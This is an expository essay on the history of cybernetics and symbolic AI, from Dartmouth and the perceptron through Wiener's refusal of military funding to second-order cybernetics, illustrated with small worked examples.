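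Ashby lacked ideas for programs. McCarthy later said that people first publicly stressed at Dartmouth that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building special machines. He thought that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not seen it this way. Alan Turing had, in a 1950 paper that hardly any of the AI pioneers had read. Two groups came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had worked with J. C. Shaw on the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

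A program has a practical advantage over a machine like the homeostat, because other people can copy it, run it and improve on it. McCarthy took the idea of processing lists of symbols from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and by the end of 1958 he was building a programming language, Lisp, around it. Lisp gave the new field a common method that students could learn by practice and use on new problems, which cybernetics had only in part.

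Mitchell judges in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the meeting produced no dramatic advances but did distinguish AI from several related efforts. The name helped with this. When McCarthy and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, people responded with enthusiasm rather than puzzlement, and the military later funded such laboratories on a much larger scale.

### One task, two methods

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a target across an open floor, and its sensor shows the target 40 degrees to the left. A cybernetician would build a servomechanism that turns the robot through half the remaining angle every second. The robot has no map, but it recovers if somebody kicks it off course, and it can follow a moving target.

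Now divide the floor into squares and build a wall across it, with a gap at the top.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | | | gap | | |
| **Row 2** | start | | wall | | target |
| **Row 1** | | | wall | | |

A robot that only ever moves closer to the target goes one square east and stops, because the wall is in front of it and every other move would take it further away. Going north, for example, would increase its distance from 3 squares to about 3.2.

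Symbolic AI uses programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The program stores the robot's square as At(1, 2), the goal as At(5, 2), the blocked squares, and the four permitted moves. It tries moves on this description, without moving the robot, until it finds a sequence that turns the expression At(1, 2) into At(5, 2). The shortest is east, north, east, east, south, east. In the Logic Theorist, the expressions were logical formulas and the moves were rules of inference.

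The difficulty is the number of possibilities. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves and more than a trillion sequences of twenty. A program that records which squares it has reached has only 13 to consider here, but chess and logic have far more possibilities. Early AI research was largely a search for heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try first.

The plan also depends on the description being right. If the wheels slip on the first move and the robot still carries out the other five, it ends up in column 4 of row 3, two moves from the target, while its program records it as being on the target. Checking the robot's position after every move and searching again from there corrects this error by putting a feedback loop around the search.

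Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, used something close to feedback. It compared the present state with the goal, identified a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. A thermostat does much the same with temperature, but the General Problem Solver worked on descriptions, so it could set an intermediate goal, such as reaching the gap.

Nothing technical, then, prevented one field from using both methods. The Open University's *Conclusion* to its teaching on the two movements associates cybernetics with feedback, the body and purposeful activity, and symbolic AI with rules, representation and abstract thought. Each side picked problems that suited its method. A machine that relies on simple feedback fails at a wall with one gap, while a machine that follows a plan without checking its progress fails on a slippery floor. Theorem-proving and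 checkers involve no such physical disturbances, so the AI researchers could ignore feedback for a long time without hurting their results.

### What cognitive science took over

Cognitive science, a field shared by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists, studies the mind as a system that processes information. Its basic assumption came out of the years of the Macy conferences. If a network of neurons and a computer made with valves can carry out the same logical operation, then one can study the operation without considering what performs it. Newell and Simon made this assumption specific by treating both a person solving a problem and a computer running a program as systems that manipulate symbols.

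Cognitive scientists added mental representation, the idea that people think using internal structures that stand for things. Eighteen binary digits carry 18 bits by Shannon's measure if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person who groups them in threes and renames each group with a digit from 0 to 7 has only six things to remember. The amount of information is the same, so explaining why grouping makes the digits easier to remember requires knowing how the person represents them. MacKay had made a similar point about meaning to the Macy group in 1951, without much success.

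Representation also gave a direct answer to Taylor's puzzle about the woman who looks for a key that no longer exists. A symbolic program can store "the key is in the drawer" as a belief and "have the key" as a goal, even if neither can ever be true. But this explained purpose by inner states again, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had tried to avoid.

Dupuy's *The Mechanization of the Mind* traces cognitive science to the Macy group and argues, in part through a chapter titled "A Poorly Loved Parent," that cognitive scientists inherited the cyberneticians' project of a science of the mind as mechanism and then disowned them. The AI founders' testimony supports the second claim. McCarthy insisted that his approach and those of Minsky, Newell and Simon were quite different from those of Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch. Minsky told McCarthy that he knew both Wiener and von Neumann but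 was not influenced by either because he disagreed with their ideas. He did, however, acknowledge McCulloch and Pitts. The AI founders rejected Wiener's feedback and statistics more firmly than the logical model of the brain.

McCarthy would also have objected to the family metaphor because he denied that the Dartmouth group was rebelling against the way psychologists studied people. He had proposed the meeting to find effective ways of doing tasks, using human behaviour only as a source of clues, and of those present only Newell and Simon studied it. In his view, AI began as a branch of computer science. This is a fair correction for AI, but it does not refute Dupuy's claim about cognitive science, because Newell and Simon belonged to both fields and carried the methods of one into the other.

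### The perceptron and its limits

The Dartmouth proposal also included neural networks. By 1955 Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets, but he changed direction after talking to Ray Solomonoff about a scheme in which a machine would learn to predict sequences of symbols. He later wrote that Solomonoff's ideas "completely replaced my older approach." He wrote this in a memorial to his friend, so he may have overstated Solomonoff's influence, but he certainly changed his approach.

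In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with weights that can change. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and fires if the total is above zero. When it fires wrongly, the rule subtracts the inputs from the weights and 1 from b. When it wrongly stays silent, the rule adds them. Here it learns "or" from two inputs, starting with every number at zero and going through the four cases in order:

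| Correction | Inputs | Mistake | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | Silent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | Fired | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | Silent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | Fired | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the fourth correction the perceptron gets every case right. This is negative feedback, but the error changes the rule the perceptron will use next time, whereas the torpedo's error changes its course.

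No perceptron of this kind can learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1. To learn it, the perceptron must not fire for 0, 0, so b cannot be above zero. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Subtracting b, which is zero or negative, cannot make that sum smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive and the perceptron fires for 1, 1, when it should not.

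Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published a book of such results, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. People often blame it for the decline of neural networks. A timeline from the National University of Singapore, which is only a lecture slide, shows neural network research almost disappearing between 1966 and 1973. If that is roughly right, the decline began before the book, and the success of symbolic programs had already drawn people away, including Minsky.

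Adding a second layer of neurons solves "exclusive or", as McCulloch and Pitts could have shown in 1943. But there was no widely known way to train such a network, because a mistake at the output does not show which of the earlier weights caused it. Backpropagation, the method that spread in 1986, uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by w = 0.5 and then by v = 2, giving 1, when the right answer is 2. A small increase in w raises the output by twice that increase, while a small increase in v raises it by only half, so the rule changes w four times as much as v. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0.7 and v becomes 2.05, and the output rises to about 1.44. Repeating the step brings the output as close to 2 as needed.

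The same method works for a network with many layers, provided each neuron's output changes smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Neural networks became popular again after 1986, keeping the McCulloch-Pitts idea of a network but dropping the all-or-nothing firing that McCulloch had defended at the Macy conferences.

### Learning from reward

Minsky's part of the 1955 proposal also described what researchers now call reinforcement learning. He wrote that a machine given only a criterion of success or failure could learn to seek goals by trial and error. He expected it to learn very slowly unless it could form abstractions about what it sensed and did.

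A reward is a poorer signal than the error in a servomechanism. The robot's sensor shows that the target is 40 degrees to the left, so the direction of the correction is obvious. A reward of 1 on reaching the target gives no hint about which of the earlier moves deserved it. Reinforcement learning handles this by giving each state a value, V, an estimate of the reward to come, and correcting it after every move:

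V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

s is the old state, s′ is the new one, r is the reward just received, α is the size of the correction, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between what the robot expected and what it now has reason to expect.

Suppose the robot on the walled floor follows the six-move route repeatedly, with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and every value starting at zero. The first run changes only the value of the last square before the target, to 1. The second run changes the square before that to 0.9, and on the sixth run the start reaches 0.59. By then the square where the simple feedback robot stopped has a value of 0.66, and the square to its north has 0.73. A robot that always moves to the higher value therefore goes north, away from the target, and round the wall. It needs no map and does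 no searching as it moves, although someone or something had to come across the route first.

Reinforcement learning draws on both sides of the 1956 division between artificial intelligence and cybernetics. Samuel's checkers program already learned partly by comparing its judgement of a position with one made after looking further ahead. Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning came from the theory of optimal control, the branch of engineering that had continued to study feedback.

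Most of the Dartmouth group had also turned away from probability, whereas Wiener's predictor had been statistical from the start. Ray Solomonoff worried that a single bad example could permanently disturb a machine without probabilities, but McCarthy thought that probabilistic methods would take up too much space. Machine learning, which developed around statistical methods, long held conferences separate from the rest of AI.

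### Which programme do trained agents support?

The Open University says that cybernetics has returned "in new guises and under new names", and that many theorists now think symbolic AI's greatest mistake was ignoring the body. Today's trained agents support the first claim better than the second. Correcting a network's weights by its errors is a cybernetic idea, but an agent that learns in a simulation lacks a physical body, as did the Logic Theorist, an early symbolic AI program.

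Richens and colleagues showed in 2025 that competent agents with long-term goals must have a world model, while agents whose goals concern only the next step do not need one. The wall in the steering example marks roughly the same boundary. The servomechanism needs no model because it only reduces the present error, and McCarthy was right that this method alone would not be enough for a machine to do complicated tasks.

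The symbolic programme's researchers were wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about where an agent's world model would come from. They wrote descriptions of the world by hand, whereas Richens and colleagues' agent acquired its model through training. The world models in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also learn to predict, and none consists of the kind of logical sentences McCarthy hoped to write. In this respect current practice is closer to Wiener's predictor.

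Minsky's 1955 statement has held up better than either programme in its pure form. He expected a machine trained by success and failure to build up an "abstract model of the environment" and to try out solutions inside it before acting. The 2025 theorem supports the first part for competent agents but does not address the second, because Richens and colleagues recovered the model from behaviour alone, as the 1943 paper recommended. Researchers would have to examine an agent's internal workings to find out whether it plans with the model.

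## Did Wiener's refusal of military money weaken the movement?

In the 1960s the American military paid for much of the research on symbolic AI. Wiener, the best-known figure in cybernetics, had publicly refused to help it since 1947, and Malapi-Nelson notes that some people count this among the reasons cybernetics fell from favour. This explanation combines the claims that Wiener was right to refuse, that refusing harmed him, and that it harmed the field. Each claim needs separate evidence, because the refusal could have harmed Wiener without harming his colleagues.

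### What Wiener refused

A research scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

Wiener first conceded that the man could get the paper from the government organisation that owned it. Scholars had always given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but he thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Guided missiles, he wrote, could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect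 Americans at all.

He also objected to secrecy. During the war, military agencies had restricted what scientists on related projects, or even the same one, could tell one another. He thought that continuing this in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He knew he was now censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

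So in the letter Wiener refuses to provide a document and does not mention funding. He wrote about funding that August, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose title called the armed services unfit "almoners", or givers of charity, for education and science. According to Triclot, who cites the article, Wiener kept writing against the hydrogen bomb and the arms race until the Korean War. Malapi-Nelson writes that he also gave up all government and military contracts.

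Wiener's later objections were about science as well as weapons. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reports a talk at Wabash College in which he said that the scientist's new importance to government and industry could endanger his intellectual health. He said that American science before the war had depended on individual scholars who shared their work voluntarily, but that radar and the atomic bomb then had to be built quickly, and every available young man was put to work on them.

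### Was he right?

The *Atlantic*'s editor called Wiener's indignation typical of many scientists who had served the country during the war. James Fenwick, a columnist for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, thought it was rare, and praised Wiener as honest and courageous at a time when, in his view, most American intellectuals showed cowardice, pessimism or confusion (Fenwick, 1947). In the second part of the column, *Pure Science*, Fenwick called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and said that critics with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had attacked it successfully (Fenwick, 1947).

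Wiener himself had admitted that his refusal was of limited use. He wrote that he could protest only "pro forma", since the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. But he valued the chance to raise the issue in public, and he drew the letter to the attention of other scientists so that they could make their own decisions.

Some of Wiener's factual claims were too strong. Guided missiles could be defensive, as the Nike anti-aircraft missile was. He was also too certain that new weapons would be used. Armies have fired conventional guided missiles in many wars, but no country fired a nuclear one at an enemy during the Cold War, and a defender of deterrence would say the missiles themselves were the reason.

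Wiener's moral argument does not depend on these claims, so someone who thought better of missiles than he did could still accept it. He argued that a scientist who knowingly helps make a weapon shares responsibility for what others do with it, and may therefore choose whom to help.

However, the rule was hard to apply. Wiener wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Two years later, his wartime theory of prediction went on public sale. This did not break his word, because the work was old. But the same mathematics removes noise from both telephone and radar signals, so a mathematician cannot publish it for one use without making it available for the other.

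### What it cost him

Wiener did not run out of money at once. The Rockefeller Foundation supported his work with Rosenblueth, and a mathematician needs little equipment.

It is also hard to name a student Wiener lost by refusing military money. The known loss, Pitts, resulted from Wiener's quarrel with McCulloch's group. Lists of Wiener's doctoral students include Amar Bose, who finished in 1956, and George Zames, who finished in 1960. Some young engineers may have chosen supervisors with military contracts instead, but few records would show it.

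He probably lost more in access. After the war MIT turned its Radiation Laboratory into the Research Laboratory of Electronics, and McCulloch gave up a permanent professorship in Illinois to work there. Malapi-Nelson reports that the laboratory had ample funds and that its research on human cognition fitted into a larger programme of military research. Wiener could therefore work beside people who had military money without taking any himself, until he quarrelled with them.

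Wiener's influence suffered in some places and not in others. Malapi-Nelson writes that Wiener's refusal made him suspect during the McCarthy years, and that his friendly relations with Soviet scientists added to the suspicion. The historian Steve Heims, who spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, found that they typically called him a great mathematician but also an eccentric. But Wiener's books sold well, and the government awarded him the National Medal of Science, which President Johnson presented in January 1964, two months before Wiener died.

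### Who took the money

Few of Wiener's colleagues followed his example, and few sponsors avoided the field because of him, so his refusal did not cut off funding for cybernetics. Von Neumann, for example, favoured a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, and the main purpose of his Princeton computer, according to Malapi-Nelson, was to help improve atomic bombs.

The clearest evidence comes from von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) reprints a list of its sponsors. Of the 25 grants between 1958 and 1974, 17 came from the armed forces (15 from the Air Force, one from the Navy and one from the Army). The other eight came from the Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation (two each), NASA, the Office of Education and two private foundations.

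The Navy's grant, from the Office of Naval Research, began on 1 January 1958, the day the laboratory opened and eleven years after Wiener's letter. The Office also sponsored the laboratory's symposium on self-organisation, held at Allerton House in Illinois on 8 and 9 June 1960. (Umpleby and some other writers date it to 1961.) Ashby, McCulloch and Beer attended, as did Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron.

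The sponsors asked for little in return. Müller says that the Air Force and Navy then had enormous budgets for basic research, and that the laboratory never supplied a product that the military used or considered valuable. The Air Force paid for work on "systems with mind-like behavior" and for the philosopher Gotthard Günther to study logics with more than two truth values. The Army paid for a project called "Notation of Movement". Hutchinson writes in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* that the Air Force did hope for practical results, such as superhuman pilots. The laboratory's machines included the numa-rete, an array of photocells that could count irregular objects placed on it.

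For its first ten years, von Foerster's laboratory had almost no teaching duties. It paid students from research projects and gave them no set curriculum, so the grants produced machines, papers and some doctorates, but no course of study that could continue without him.

British cybernetics, by contrast, had no official government funding, and Malapi-Nelson describes members of the Ratio Club pursuing the subject in their free time. The club met regularly from 1949 to 1951, less and less often until 1955, and for the last time in 1958. Nothing Wiener had done caused the lack of funding, and Malapi-Nelson attributes the club's decline partly to late journeys home, travel costs and fading novelty.

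### The larger sums for AI

Symbolic AI had a much richer patron in the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's agency for long-term research. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT a grant, usually reported as $2.2 million, to start Project MAC, followed by about $3 million a year. Project MAC mainly developed computers that many people could use at once, but it also included Minsky's AI group, so AI received only part of this money. ARPA also funded McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and Newell and Simon's at Carnegie.

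Müller's list gives no sums for Illinois, so the amounts can't be compared exactly, but the kind of support clearly differed. The laboratory's military grants each lasted one to four years, and most paid for a single named project, whereas ARPA funded whole laboratories, including their computers, year after year.

Wiener's politics do not explain why ARPA made that choice. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office from 1962 and started this funding, knew the cyberneticians' work firsthand because he had spoken at a Macy conference. He wanted computers that people could work with directly, and McCarthy and Minsky were building programs for such machines.

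If Wiener had accepted military money, his name and MIT's contacts could probably have won him an institute of cybernetics with posts, students and equipment, which the field never had at MIT. This is the best argument that his refusal hurt the field, but it assumes he wanted to run one. The plan he took to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1947 was for him and a friend to visit each other's laboratories. McCulloch did have a funded group at MIT, and it did not become a department of cybernetics either.

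### The Mansfield Amendment and the end of the laboratory

In late 1969 Congress attached to the military budget an amendment named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate's Democratic majority leader. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Umpleby describes the amendment as an attempt to reduce campus unrest over the Vietnam War and says it cut off the Illinois laboratory's funds. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* also puts it first among the laboratory's obstacles.

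The dates on Müller's list suggest that the trouble started a little earlier. The table counts the grants in force on 1 July of each year.

| Year | All grants | Military grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2 |
| 1964 | 3 | 2 |
| 1966 | 5 | 4 |
| 1968 | 7 | 5 |
| 1969 | 4 | 3 |
| 1970 | 3 | 2 |
| 1971 | 1 | 1 |
| 1972 | 1 | 1 |
| 1973 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 1 | 0 |

The number of grants had fallen from seven to four before Congress passed the amendment, and the Air Force made one more afterwards, which ran from October 1970 to September 1972. The count is a rough measure because grants vary in size, but the early decline fits Hutchinson's account, in which von Foerster was already struggling to interest his Pentagon sponsors in a computer that could understand ordinary language, let alone in philosophy and experimental teaching. The amendment then made it very hard to replace the grants that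 ran out.

The amendment also applied to ARPA, but the AI laboratories survived it. They had more money to begin with and could more easily point to uses for their work. Hutchinson writes that cybernetics had been dissolving anyway as military and civilian research money moved into computer science, robotics, AI and cognitive science.

The amendment did not stop civilian agencies from supporting the laboratory. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a network of terminals through which citizens could question a shared store of knowledge in everyday language. The National Science Foundation had asked for basic research on national needs but turned them down. Müller quotes the anonymous referees on the laboratory's late proposals. A specialist in perception doubted that the proposed machines could cope with human cognition, a computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a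 social scientist questioned the social use of studying cognition. A fourth, who seemed to know the AI work at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

Each referee judged the plan by the standards of his own subject, and there was no established body of cyberneticians to review it. The referees may also have been right, since understanding unrestricted language was far beyond the computers of 1972. Von Foerster told Müller decades later that the chances of success had been "extremely good", but the laboratory never got beyond prototypes.

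The university had little reason to rescue the laboratory. Students in one of von Foerster's courses had published *The Whole University Catalogue*, which critics called obscene and faulted for discussing drug use, and he had to justify himself at a hearing. In June 1974, seeing no hope of money, he asked to retire. A private foundation in San Francisco paid for the last project, a course and book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*.

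The laboratory shut down in stages over the next two years, before some doctoral students had finished their degrees. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) quotes a letter from the summer of 1975 in which von Foerster's wife Mai compared him to an amputee. Müller cites a report that nobody at the university remembered the laboratory ten years after it closed.

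## What was second-order cybernetics?

The Illinois laboratory's last project, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, took its title from a talk by Margaret Mead. The phrase became a name for second-order cybernetics, a programme that includes the observer in the system it describes. By the late 1980s, second-order cybernetics was the main focus of the American Society for Cybernetics.

### Mead's proposal

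Mead's idea was originally about how to run a learned society. In December 1955 she went to Atlanta for one of the founding meetings of a society for general systems theory, and found it conventional and uninspired. She suggested that the founders use what they knew about systems and boundaries to decide how large the society should be and how it should grow. By her account, they laughed. Dubberly and Pangaro, in an essay on cybernetics and design, quote her recollection that Ashby replied, "You mean we should apply our principles to ourselves?"

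In *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, Sweeting (2025) suggests that the idea goes back to a 1944 letter from Gregory Bateson to Mead. Bateson was planning a programme to train anthropologists, and worked out the proportions of teachers to students and of newcomers to existing members. He worried that if people joined too quickly, they would destroy the way of thinking they had come to learn.

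In 1967 Mead put the proposal to the American Society for Cybernetics at its first conference. In the printed version, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (Mead, 1968), she asked how many members the Society wanted, which groups they should come from, and how it would "keep from getting steadily older". She also asked whether it should plan to disband in ten years, with an option to extend the date.

Von Foerster was editing the proceedings and needed a title for Mead's paper, but she was away on fieldwork, so he made one up. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, her suggestion received little attention, but the title came into general use for something else.

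### Observed and observing systems

Von Foerster used the title again for a 1974 talk to the Society in Philadelphia. The printed version, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1979), distinguished first-order cybernetics, "the cybernetics of observed systems", from second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems.

A first-order account of a thermostat describes the sensor, the heater and the room. A second-order account also covers who decided to treat them as one system, and why that person calls 20 degrees its goal. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask had already made a similar distinction between an observer stating a system's purpose and an observer stating his own purpose.

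Von Foerster started from a remark by the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." He added that anything said is also said to an observer. Two observers with a shared language form the smallest possible society, so he thought any science of society has to include the people who practise it.

He then attacked objectivity, which he defined as the rule that an observer's properties must not enter the description. He called the rule nonsense, because an observer without properties could not describe anything. This argument proves less than he claimed. A person needs eyes to read a thermometer, but the reading does not have to mention them. Scientists ask only that other observers get the same reading, which they often do.

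His example of obscenity is more convincing. He said that if Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting. Some descriptions depend heavily on who gives them and others hardly at all, so we have to find out which kind each one is.

Von Foerster also wanted people to take responsibility by stating their own purposes. Otherwise, he said, somebody else would do it for them, and they could excuse their actions by saying they had only obeyed orders.

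### Autopoiesis

Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela, both visitors to von Foerster's laboratory, provided the programme's biological theory. They called living things autopoietic, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep it going, including the boundary between it and its surroundings.

The standard example is a cell. Its enzymes build the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together. When an enzyme wears out, the cell builds another. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but not its own robots and walls. Ashby's homeostat kept its readings within limits but did not make its own coils.

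This bears on Nahas's objection that a navy gave the torpedo its goal. A thermostat measures its error against a setting that somebody chose, and it still exists if the room gets cold. A cell that stops rebuilding its membrane soon ceases to exist, so success and failure matter to the cell in a way that they don't to the thermostat. Maturana and Varela did not draw this conclusion at first. They held that a cell only undergoes chemical changes and that purpose belongs to an observer's description of it, a view close to that of the 1943 paper on purpose.

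The definition excludes viruses because a virus relies on a host cell to make its parts. Von Neumann had wanted to study viruses as the simplest things that reproduce. Biologists can check whether a particular chemical network meets the definition, but no experiment can refute the definition itself.

### Pask's conversation theory

Pask built some of the first teaching machines, and his conversation theory is about how people and machines learn. Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers, describes the puzzle that interested Pask. Two people, one of whom knows something the other doesn't, sit in a room for a few days, and at the end both know it.

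Pask answered that they reach an understanding by explaining things to each other and correcting the result. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil that ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. The pupil can repeat the answer and describe the method, which is to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply. To find out whether the pupil understands, the teacher asks why this works. If the pupil says that two quarters of a pizza make a half, the teacher can compare that explanation with her own and correct it if necessary. Pask called this teachback.

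The exchange is a feedback loop, but each person both sends messages and judges the result. They can also talk about the conversation itself, as when the pupil asks for an example with money instead of pizza. MacKay had been unable to offer the Macy group a simple measure of meaning. Teachback does not provide one either, but it is a practical test of whether two people share a meaning.

### The cosine button

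Von Foerster's own contribution was an account of objects. One can illustrate it by setting a calculator to radians, entering any number, and pressing the cosine button repeatedly. The table shows the results of starting from 1 and from 100.

| Presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 | 1 | 0.540 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.793 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.739 |
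| Start at 100 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.651 | 0.796 | 0.700 | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.739 |

Both rows settle near 0.739, the number that is its own cosine. Close to that number, each press moves the display to the other side of it, about two thirds as far away as before. The result depends on the operation, not the starting number. If the calculator is set to degrees, the same button leads to about 0.9998.

Von Foerster adapted an idea of the psychologist Jean Piaget and wrote that what a person observes now results from an operation, which he called COORD, on what the person observed a moment ago:

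obs(t + 1) = COORD(obs(t))

If the observations settle, they reach a value that COORD leaves unchanged. Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, and suggested that objects are names, or "tokens", for stable behaviour of this kind. For example, when someone turns a cup in their hands, each movement changes what they see and feel, which guides the next movement. On this view, "cup" is the name for whatever stays constant throughout.

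*Objects*, a set of lecture slides on the paper (Choe, 2007), gives some of von Foerster's own examples. One operation halves a number and adds 1. Repeating this from 4 gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2. Another operation, taking e to the power of the cosine of a number, can alternate forever between about 2.445 and 0.464. Von Foerster used this pair of values to represent two people who each become stable only through the other.

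The calculator is a poor model of perception because nothing enters it from outside after the first number, whereas a person holding a cup keeps getting new signals from it. We can add a world to the halving example by having the perceiver do the halving and the world supply the number added. The result settles at 2 if the world supplies 1 and at 6 if it supplies 3, so the same perceiver arrives at different results because the world is different. The mathematics therefore fits an observer who discovers an independent world just as well as one who constructs a world.

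Repeated operations also need not settle at all. Doubling 1 repeatedly gives larger numbers without limit. In *Eigenform*, a mathematical essay on von Foerster's idea, Kauffman says that every recursion has a fixed point, but he counts imaginary ones, such as an endless nest of boxes. Von Foerster also left COORD unspecified, so nobody can use his equation to predict what a particular person will see and test the prediction.

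### Relativism

If each observer's operations produce that observer's objects, it is unclear why people agree about anything. Kauffman answers that people avoid solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists, to the extent that they share operations. But the obvious reason they share them is that they have similar bodies, which evolved in the same world. Kauffman does not deny an underlying reality, and points out that nobody can walk through a brick wall by thinking about it differently, though a neutrino, a particle that hardly interacts with matter, passes through easily. In this form the doctrine is sensible, but few physicists would disagree with it.

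In a lecture to family therapists in Paris, von Foerster said that people can freely decide only questions that are "in principle undecidable", because the rules of a subject such as arithmetic have already settled the others. One of his examples was the origin of the universe, which he thought undecidable because nobody was there to watch it. He said that a person's account of that origin would tell him who the person was.

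He supported this with Kurt Gödel's proof that systems such as *Principia Mathematica* contain statements they can neither prove nor refute. But that proof does not show that we can't learn about events nobody witnessed. Geologists date volcanic eruptions that nobody saw, and the faint radiation von Foerster mentioned in the same passage is evidence about the early universe. Relativism also weakens his ethics. If an official claims that he had no choice, holding him responsible requires being able to say that the claim is false.

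### What including the modeller adds

The case for the programme is stronger when a description changes the thing it describes. Suppose the main road into a town always takes 30 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. Ten drivers switch to the side road for each minute that a traffic app predicts it will save.

If the app publishes the empty-road time of 10 minutes, 200 drivers switch and the trip takes 20. If it then publishes 20, only 100 switch and the trip takes 15. Publishing each new trip time in turn gives 17.5, then 16.25, and the forecast settles at about 16.7 minutes, the only figure that remains correct after drivers have read it. This figure is the kind of stable result von Foerster had in mind, and to find it the forecaster has to include the forecast in the model.

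The example supports second-order cybernetics but not its attack on objectivity, because anyone with a watch can check the 16.7 minutes. It also did not require a new field, since Herbert Simon had proved in 1954 that a pollster can in principle allow for the effect of a published forecast on voters.

Asking about the observer also clears up some older disputes. Taylor's complaint that almost anything could count as a goal was really about the failure to specify an observer. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem about regulators, an observer explicitly chooses which states are good.

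Second-order cyberneticians produced few testable results, and some did not think they should. Larry Richards wrote in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Communication and Anti-Communication* (1996) that the field's questions "tend to be those that are in principle undecidable". Umpleby lists one testable consequence, that people who accept constructivism (the view that observers construct what they know) will be more tolerant, but he gives no evidence for it. Pask's theory is easier to test, because a teacher can check whether pupils who explain a lesson back remember more of it than pupils who reread it.

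In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk to the Cybernetics Society in Britain, Pickering (2025) admires the early cyberneticians for their robots, biological computers and artworks. He complains that since the 1970s the field has given these up for talk about conversation, management and ethics. Pask himself had built machines and artworks, including the Musicolour machine and an installation called Colloquy of Mobiles.

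The programme also had critics inside the field. According to Sweeting, Klaus Krippendorff, an Illinois graduate who heard Mead's talk, understood her to be asking cyberneticians to accept responsibility for how their systems were changing society. He thought von Foerster's emphasis on a single observer kept too much of the old idea of science.

### Therapists, sociologists and designers

The idea spread furthest in family therapy. After von Foerster retired to California, he exchanged ideas with Paul Watzlawick, John Weakland and others at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto. A therapist using ordinary feedback might notice that a father shouts because his son stays out late, and that the son stays out because his father shouts. A second-order therapist also considers her own part in the loop. If she seems to take the son's side, the father may shout more, or stop coming.

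In 2005 the journal Kybernetes published several articles by therapists on what they owed to von Foerster, including one on how a diagnosis can "invent" an illness. These articles are good evidence of his influence, but they don't show whether families did better under therapy shaped by his ideas than under other treatments.

In sociology, Niklas Luhmann used autopoiesis to describe society as a system of communications that produce further communications. Umpleby credits him with bringing the idea to social scientists in Europe, where interest in second-order cybernetics was strong. The transfer is loose, because molecules in a cell help to make one another, while a remark leads to a reply only if a person thinks of one. Lutterer (2005), in *Systemics*, argues that systemic thinking has limits and that Luhmann's theory is flawed because it ignores them.

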